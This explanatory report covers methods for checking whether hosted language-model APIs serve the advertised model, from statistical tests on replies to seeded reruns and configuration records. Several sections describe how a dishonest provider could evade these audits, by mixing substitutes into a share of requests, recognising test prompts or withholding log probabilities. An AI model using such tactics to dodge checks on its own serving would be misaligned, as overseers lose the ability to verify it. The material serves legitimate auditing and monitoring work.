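Customers of a hosted model see only the text of its replies and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so they may not know whether today's service uses the exact engine and number format listed in a published evaluation. Two replies to the same prompt may differ because of sampling or rounding, even if the provider has changed nothing.

Deciding whether a service has changed is a statistical problem. The null hypothesis is that old and new replies come from the same probability distribution. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it detects a change when there was none, and its power is how often it detects a change that really happened.

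Researchers often accept a false-alarm rate of 5% for a statistical test, but that is too high for continuous monitoring. A customer who ran the test every hour for a year would get about 438 false alarms.

### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for a change by comparing the full range of a model's replies. It argues that rerunning a benchmark, the obvious check, is limited because short-answer benchmarks cover few of the tasks people use models for, and greedy decoding checks only the most likely tokens. Later methods build on the paper's formulation of the problem.

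The test needs a reference to compare against. For an open-weight model, the tester can run the published weights on their own machine. For a closed model, the reference has to be replies saved earlier from the same service, so a customer who starts saving replies only after suspecting a change has no reference from before it.

The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and the service several times each, with the same sampling settings. For every pair of replies to one prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes

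D = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between them)

D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. Suppose two replies from the same source typically match at 12 of 50 positions. If a reference reply and a service reply also match at 12, D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

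To find out whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recompute D each time. If only 2% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the tester can report a change at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, asking each to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions, including quantized ones and ones with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as a provider's own). It detected a switch to FP16 much less reliably. This is a drawback for anyone who needs identical arithmetic, but it also means small rounding differences rarely trigger the test.

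In the summer of 2024, the team used the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one Llama model from one provider, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only one or two alarms would be expected by chance if all 31 endpoints matched Meta's weights. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different language model would have been.

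### Ranking replies against a local copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply from the service for each prompt. They ask how typical that reply is of the real model, which the tester runs locally:

1. The service answers each prompt once, and the local model answers it many times.
2. The local model scores every reply. It looks up each token's rank among its own candidates for that position, with 1 for the most likely, and averages the logarithms of the ranks. A three-token reply with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0.46.
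3. The tester finds what share of the local replies scored lower than the service's reply, breaking ties at random.
4. If the models are the same, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts.

The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts, and rᵢ is the i-th smallest share. Four evenly spaced shares (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give ω² = 0.02. If the service's replies all look unusual for the local model, with shares of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61. Chance would produce a value at least that high less than 5% of the time.

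Zhu and colleagues tested four kinds of substitution: a quantized version, a hidden system prompt that encouraged harmful answers, a fine-tuned version, and a different model. With the same number of requests, their test had more power than the MMD test in every case. It was also less affected by small mismatches in sampling settings.

The method works only for open-weight models, and running the largest ones locally is expensive. The local copy also has its own serving configuration. If the tester applies the wrong chat template, the test may report a change even though the provider has served the model correctly.

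### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A reply's text shows which tokens the server picked, but not how likely the other candidates were. Some services also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that these are enough to detect a change from a single token of output.

Their prompt is the letter "x". Log probabilities vary between identical requests, mainly because of rounding, so the test compares averages:

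S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the old and new samples, and n is the number of tokens observed. If one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.76 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, then S = (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.08. Shuffling the samples again shows how often chance would produce a value that large.

To compare methods, the team made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or removing some weights. The table reports AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

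| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume that the tester samples each prompt once an hour. The tests compared groups of ten samples, so at that rate the tester would need about ten hours after a change to collect a full new group.

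Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required the removal of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required the removal of half. Many of the changes in this comparison were deliberately tiny, which partly explains why Model Equality Testing did worse than in its original study. All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

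Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among the 14 endpoints of the provider Fireworks (2.2 per endpoint per year) and 11 among the 71 of Chutes (0.8 per endpoint per year).

The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

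### Border inputs

The same group and two other researchers later developed a method that needs only output tokens (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

At a low temperature, the output is extremely sensitive to small changes when candidate tokens are tied. Suppose a prompt has two candidate tokens, and a change in the model raises the first one's logit by 0.02. The table shows how the first token's probability changes at different temperatures and logit leads over the second token.

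| Lead before the change | Temperature | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A tester could detect a move from 50% to 88% in a few dozen replies, but would need many thousands to detect one from 50% to 50.5%. Lowering the temperature hides the change completely when one token already has a clear lead.

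The paper's theory expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens it reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) · d² / T²

where p is the probability of one token and d is the change in the gap between the logits. For a tie and a change of 0.02, SNR² is 0.0001 at temperature 1.0 and 1 at temperature 0.01. The number of replies needed is inversely proportional to SNR², so the higher temperature requires roughly 10,000 times as many. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T² as the temperature falls, and the ratio goes to zero.

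In exact arithmetic, two logits would almost never be equal, but Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent ties, which they attribute to limited precision and to rounding that varies between requests. The near-ties that make output vary at temperature zero therefore provide the most sensitive probes. On a server with batch-invariant kernels, greedy decoding would always return the same token for a given prompt, so a tester would have to use a temperature slightly above zero.

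Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) has two stages. The tester first sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, keeps five whose first token varies, and samples each of those prompts 50 times to get a baseline. To check for a change later, the tester sends each prompt three more times and compares how often each token appears with the baseline.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all start with the same one 25% of the time, so a single prompt could easily seem to have lost its tie when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

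On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT detected changes with an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 for models altered by a single step of fine-tuning.

The team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. The method failed on two endpoints where Amazon's Bedrock service hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token the model wrote. Border inputs for a model at one provider were more likely than other prompts to work for the same model at another provider, but they did not help with other models.

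In a separate trial, the team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. To exclude brief fluctuations, they counted a change only if the difference stayed small for at least four days and then large for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matched Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two more may reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model.

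### Providers that mix models or withhold information

These tests are easiest to apply when a provider treats every request alike. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a provider secretly uses a cheaper model and tries to avoid detection.

A provider can substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. If s is the share it substitutes, the replies follow the distribution

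P_mixed = (1 − s) · P_original + s · P_substitute

The MMD statistic is a squared distance, so it is proportional to the square of s, the share of replies replaced. If replacing every reply gives a value of 6, replacing 20% of them gives 6 × 0.2² = 0.24, which is much harder to distinguish from chance.

The same problem arises without deception. In August 2025, one of Anthropic's faults initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If each request independently had that chance of reaching a faulty server, one B3IT check of 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of getting at least one affected reply. A single odd reply would not have raised an alarm. When the fault peaked at 16% of requests, the chance would have been 93%. But the routing was "sticky", so a real monitor might have reached the same healthy server every time.

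A provider can also recognize a test and answer it with the correct model. Benchmark questions and repeated requests to continue the letter "x" are both easy to match against a list. Finally, a provider can stop returning log probabilities. Cai and colleagues note that several major services restricted related features after researchers used them to reconstruct a model's logits. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 log probabilities, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

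| Method | If the provider withholds log probabilities | If the provider looks for test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Still works | Repeats of the same prompts are easy to spot |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Still works | Sends ordinary questions once each, so is hard to spot |
| Log-probability tracking | Cannot run | A one-letter prompt is easy to spot |
| Border Input Tracking | Still works | Repeated one-token prompts are easy to spot |

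A tester could hide Model Equality Testing better by using prompts from real work, but it would still need several replies to each one.

Cai and colleagues also found Model Equality Testing much weaker than Gao and colleagues had. Even when every reply came from an 8-bit version of a smaller model, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually at a rate little above the 5% expected from false alarms. Cai and colleagues shuffled the replies to estimate how much difference would arise by chance. Gao and colleagues warn that this can make the test less likely to detect a real difference, but it may not explain the whole gap between the two findings. A negative result therefore does not show that the provider is serving the model at its original precision.

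Two simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is can reveal its family, but models correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden system prompt saying they were Llama made models misidentify their family much more often.

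### What an alarm means

A positive result shows that a service's replies have changed, but not why. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not try to separate changes in the weights from changes in the system prompt, kernels or GPUs, since any of them could affect an application. Moving to new hardware, adding a safety instruction or replacing the model could all produce the same result.

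An alarm from a more sensitive test is also less informative about safety. One step of fine-tuning may measurably shift the probabilities of the token after the letter "x" without changing any refusals, but a new instruction that applies only to chemistry requests might hardly affect those probabilities.

The MMD test can be adapted to measure behavior that matters more directly, such as accuracy or refusals. Gao and colleagues explain that the test detects changes in accuracy if it records only whether each reply is correct. If it recorded only whether each reply was a refusal, the statistic would be the squared difference in refusal rates on each prompt, averaged across prompts. Opposite changes on different prompts would both add to this average, whereas they cancel out in a net change. But the test would ignore everything else in the text, so it would need more replies to detect that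 anything had changed. A monitor that needs few replies is therefore most useful as a trigger for repeating a safety test, and it can't replace one.

### User complaints as evidence

Most customers run none of these tests, and a suspected change usually becomes public through complaints on social media. The people who complain are self-selected and have no controlled baseline. Suppose a model fails 10% of tasks at random, and a million people give it five tasks each in one day. About 8,600 of them will see at least three failures, although nothing has changed. If even a small fraction of them post about it, the model can seem to have gotten worse overnight.

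The reports about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show how hard it is to assess claims that a model has changed. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese technology news item from 快科技, reports that praise gave way within days of the launch to complaints that the model had become less intelligent. Users writing in Chinese seemed worst affected, and many believed the service was sending their requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released an app update on September 15 that some users said helped, but the article cites no statement from the company that there was a fault.

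The article recommends a web page that claims to identify a GPT model from the "random" numbers it generates. The idea is reasonable because models differ in which numbers they tend to generate. But the article gives no false-alarm rate and no evidence that the page can distinguish a weaker model from Astra with a different system prompt or reasoning effort. The page therefore adds little evidence beyond the users' impressions.

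Astra's launch scores were not a stable baseline either. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several of them after announcing the model on September 3.

On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident notice that listed three parts of the API as affected. In the first update, OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue. The notice is a reason to take complaints about 6.1 Sol from that day seriously, but it does not confirm the earlier complaints about Astra, a different model.

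Other complaints turned out to be justified. In May 2026, OpenAI began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. It applied a fix about eight hours later, according to the status history in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). The blogger Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, attributed the problem in Codex to two bugs from the previous 48 hours.

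Willison observes that complaints about models getting worse often prove unfounded, but he reported an exception in August 2025. Anthropic had confirmed that a change to its inference software degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and its notice listed symptoms users could check for, including malformed replies and failed tool calls.

Users who complained in spring 2026 that Claude had gotten worse were right, but many also suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model to save money or computing power, which was never confirmed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on April 16 that Anthropic said it had lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. A week later, Anthropic's postmortem added two other causes, the reasoning bug and the length limits, which shows that a provider's first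 explanation can be incomplete even when it admits a change.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of a decline in a model's performance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently gained a large number of new users, and more users will produce more complaints even if the failure rate stays the same.

Users' expectations can also change while the model stays the same. People may give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, or compare its ordinary replies with the best early ones they remember. Either could explain an earlier wave of complaints, described in The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, that Claude forgot tasks and struggled with basic coding. Anthropic replied that it had made no changes. The company could have missed a fault, but the complaints alone don't show that there was one.

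The confirmed cases suggest that a complaint is stronger evidence when changed expectations are a poor explanation for it. Changed expectations cannot explain a Thai word in an English reply, and they do not predict a problem that starts on a particular day, or one that affects Claude Code but not the same model through the API, as in spring 2026. The best evidence an ordinary user can collect is a set of saved prompts with several dated replies to each. If the same prompts later produce clearly worse replies over several repeats, and someone who doesn't know the dates agrees, neither memory nor a harder task can explain the difference.

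## How operators and auditors verify a deployment

Tests that use only an API can show that a service has changed, but rarely what it should have returned. Someone who has the model's weights can rerun a request on a trusted copy and compare the results. Customers can do this for an open-weight model, and a developer can do it for its own closed one. With the same type of GPU, the same software and batch-invariant kernels, the outputs should match exactly. Most hosts use different hardware or engines from the verifier's, so the comparison has to allow for some rounding differences.

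### Rerunning a reply with a shared seed

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., November 2025) proposes a method that tolerates rounding but leaves a host little room to cheat. It relies on how vLLM and most other modern engines sample, which is to add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. If the host and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same numbers and should almost always pick the same token, even at temperature 1.

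1. The host answers a request using a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the whole reply through its own copy in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the reply. One mismatch does not derail the rest, because the verifier always continues from the host's text.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the seeded random numbers and finds the token it would have picked.
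4. It measures how far the host's token fell short of that token.
5. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted runs.

The gap in step 4 is

δ = (z_v + T · g_v) − (z_c + T · g_c)

Here z is a logit, g is a random number and T is the temperature. The letter v marks the verifier's token and c marks the host's. If the two tokens match, δ is zero. The method caps very large gaps so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

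Suppose the verifier's logits are 5.0 for "fee" and 4.2 for "charge", at temperature 1. The seed adds 0.30 to "fee" and 1.05 to "charge", so the totals are 5.30 and 5.25. If the host wrote "charge", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the seed instead added −0.40 to "charge", its total would be 3.80 and the gap would be 1.50, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. A verifier without the seed would see nothing unusual about "charge" in either case, because the model picks it 31% of the time.

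A single token is weak evidence, because even a badly configured host usually picks the right one. With Llama 3.1 8B, a 4-bit version chose the same token as the verifier 92% of the time, compared with 99% for correctly configured hosts. The size of the rare gaps is stronger evidence. Excluding tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p cut-off would have removed, about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12 for a correctly configured host and above 2.69 for the 4-bit version.

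### How many tokens it takes

The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three models to check. The table shows how well the method separated four faults from correct runs on several kinds of hardware, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
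| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 key-value cache | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate below 1% needs more text. At that rate, the method took about 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit weights reliably. Even with 10,000 tokens, it detected the temperature change no better than chance. When the host and the verifier used the same GPU type and engine, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault tested.

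The verifier also has to decide which differences are harmless. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly in Hugging Face's transformers library gave an average gap of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from 4-bit weights on vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main baseline because it would have hidden real faults. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead measures a host's distance from an idealized full-precision run, on the grounds that rounding in the correct model gives a stable spread of distances, while a substituted model gives larger ones.

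The shared seed makes it harder for a host to deceive an auditor. A host can lower the temperature of a 4-bit model until its replies are as probable on average as the original's. A test based on average probability then missed the quantization, but the seeded test still detected it.

Several kinds of cheating remain possible. Many services don't let customers set a seed, and a verifier also needs to know exactly how the host samples. Greedy decoding avoids both problems, but a dishonest host could then pass the check by serving the correct model only at temperature zero. The team did not test the method on speculative decoding.

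A cooperative host can supply stronger evidence by sending a compressed copy of the model's activations with each reply. With these activations, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999. Activations show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text, since a host could run any reply through the right model afterward.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the greedy version on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq's score fell between those of the BF16 model and the same model with an FP8 cache, close to what it advertised. SiliconFlow matched the FP8 model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score is therefore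 a reason to compare templates before accusing a host of quantizing the model.

### Exact reruns on ordinary engines

Later work suggests that verifiers may not need to tolerate rounding at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran models on unmodified vLLM and transformers and got identical bits whenever these conditions matched:

- the GPU model
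- the exact weights, in the format served
- the way the host divides the model among GPUs
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a server runs, and logging it takes one number per step. If the engine mixes prompt processing with decoding, the log also needs each request's length and phase. The content of the other requests in the batch affected the result only for a few integer-quantized models whose kernels used atomic adds, including a GPTQ version of Qwen3 8B with one of vLLM's two kernels.

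Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It matched the feed-forward layers of Qwen3 4B bit for bit on four types of NVIDIA GPU. An auditor could therefore check a host's results exactly without owning the same hardware. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' chips.

With exact matching, rounding differences can be used as evidence about the host's setup. If a host secretly adds requests to a batch, the rounding will often change and reveal the extra requests. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence because they produce the same output for a given request at every batch size.

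An auditor can check a random sample instead of every reply. If 0.1% of a host's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are.

Other projects design the service so that its outputs can be checked exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes by having independent parties rerun a request, which works only if reruns by honest parties match bit for bit. *Vosti* (2026) adds machine-checked proofs that its engine returns the same logits however it batches or caches requests, although the proofs assume the compiler is correct. *Sable* (2026) has the host attach a cryptographic proof that lets the verifier check the weights, the sampling and the stopping rule without rerunning the model. Speed was the main obstacle for earlier systems of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter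 model would take about 18 days.

### How Moonshot AI tests other hosts

A developer can also check hosts by behavior. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host of its Kimi models and compares the tool calls with those from its own service. Trigger similarity measures whether the two services call tools on the same requests:

F1 = 2 · both / (2 · both + host only + Moonshot only)

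The terms are the numbers of requests on which both services call a tool or only one does. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the required format. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 on November 15, 2025.

| Host | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
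| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

When Moonshot repeated the test, its own service averaged only 84% because sampling varies, so the company accepts scores above 80%. vLLM reached 83.6% after the template repairs described earlier. It called tools at about the right times, but a quarter of its calls were still invalid. A host needs to pass on both timing and validity, since Groq had the opposite problem and made valid calls on the wrong requests.

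Moonshot later expanded the test. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the poor benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings, so the new version first checks that a host enforces the required settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, which implements this check, counts only an explicit "bad request" error as a rejection, so an unreliable server does not pass by timing out. The expanded test then runs two image tests, a coding test, the tool-call test and a mathematics test whose long replies expose cache bugs and quantization losses that short replies hide. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

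None of these tests measures refusals, so a host could pass even if its compressed cache had weakened them. Half of the tool-call requests are public, so a host could also tune its service to them.

### A record of the configuration

Every method of verification needs a record of what the host is supposed to run. Verma recommends writing it before launch, because a record reconstructed later may omit the setting that caused a problem. The record should identify files by fixed revisions and hashes, which are short fingerprints of their contents, because a label such as "main" can later point to different weights. An automatic check can block a release if the record is missing a field.

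The following invented record describes the bank's fee assistant.

| Field | Recorded value | Change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen3-8B, revision a41f9c2, file hashes | New files under the old name |
| Precision | BF16 weights and KV cache | A switch to an FP8 cache |
| Hardware | One H100 per copy of the model | Traffic moved to A100s |
| Engine | vLLM 0.23, container hash 7d20e1 | An update with new defaults |
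| Kernels | FlashAttention, CUDA graphs on, batch-invariant mode off | A different attention library |
| Cache policy | Prefix caching on, no eviction | Deletion of old tokens |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, no repetition penalty, limit of 16,384 tokens, thinking on | A shorter limit or lower effort |
| Chat template | Hash 93be04 | A missing turn marker |
| System prompt | Version 14, hash c5518a | A new limit on length |
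| Corpus | Snapshot of November 30, 2026; 400-token chunks; embedding model revision 2b7e; k = 5 | A new article that displaces the fee schedule |

This record lets an engineer recreate the conditions, but the model may still produce different text. For an exact replay, Verma would also save the order and batching of the requests, the state of the cache and the random-number generator, and an image of the software environment.

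Even a complete record of a deployment cannot show which server handled a request. In Anthropic's routing fault, the long-context servers received requests meant for other servers, but they could still have matched their own record. An operator can make such errors detectable by saving the record's identifier with every reply.

### Before and after a release

Before a release, the operator can run a paired flip test on the old and new configurations. The test should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary work. Gond and colleagues point out that deterministic inference makes integration tests easier, because any change in the output then has a cause other than chance.

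Tests that start from a clean state can miss faults that depend on earlier requests. *TokTier* (2026) describes a widely used tokenizer that returned different token IDs for the same text if it had already processed a long opening of that text, as it does whenever a conversation grows by one message. Replaying recorded sessions exposed the bug in 39 of 40 cases, while every test that started a fresh process passed. The number of tokens was still correct, so a length check would not have caught the bug. Release tests should therefore include long sessions, and the Claude Code reasoning bug is a reason to include sessions that have been idle.

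The operator next gives the new configuration to a small share of users. This limits the damage from faults that appear only in real use, but it provides little evidence about refusals. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 requests a day, sends 1% of them to the new version, and one request in every 1,000 is harmful. The new version would receive about one harmful request a day. To learn much about refusals before the full release, the operator has to add test requests.

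Staff can help find faults at this stage only if they use what customers use. InfoQ (2026) lists differences between internal and public builds among the reasons Anthropic missed its three Claude Code problems.

After the release, test requests should go through the same load balancer as customers' requests so they can reach a misconfigured server. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault first did, about 373 independent test requests give a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Someone still has to recognize the bad reply, and a trusted rerun of sampled traffic can help. *TokTier* rechecks the tokenization of live requests. With 5% of requests sampled, it caught half of its simulated faults within 13 faulty requests and 90% within 42.

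A developer could use the same seeded test to check its own model's replies. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the bug, but a score that counted only the most extreme gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. An operator should therefore track both.

### When a verified service is still unsafe

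A rerun shows whether a service matches its declared configuration. If that configuration is a 4-bit model that complies with most of the harmful requests the original model refused, an honest host will still pass every check, and its harmful replies will match the verifier's token for token. A passing result supports a safety claim only if someone has tested whether that same configuration refuses harmful requests.

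Monitoring average quality doesn't fill this gap, because a model can refuse fewer harmful requests while its quality scores hold steady, as Kadadekar's quantized versions did. The index of refusal phrases can flag some suspect weights, and the per-channel diagnostic can help repair a compressed cache, but both need harmful prompts.

The choice of prompts also limits what reruns can detect. A verifier who samples only questions about bank fees could find a perfect match and miss a hidden instruction that affects other topics. An auditor who wants to know whether a service still refuses harmful requests has to send some to the production servers, judge the replies, and include those exchanges in the reruns.
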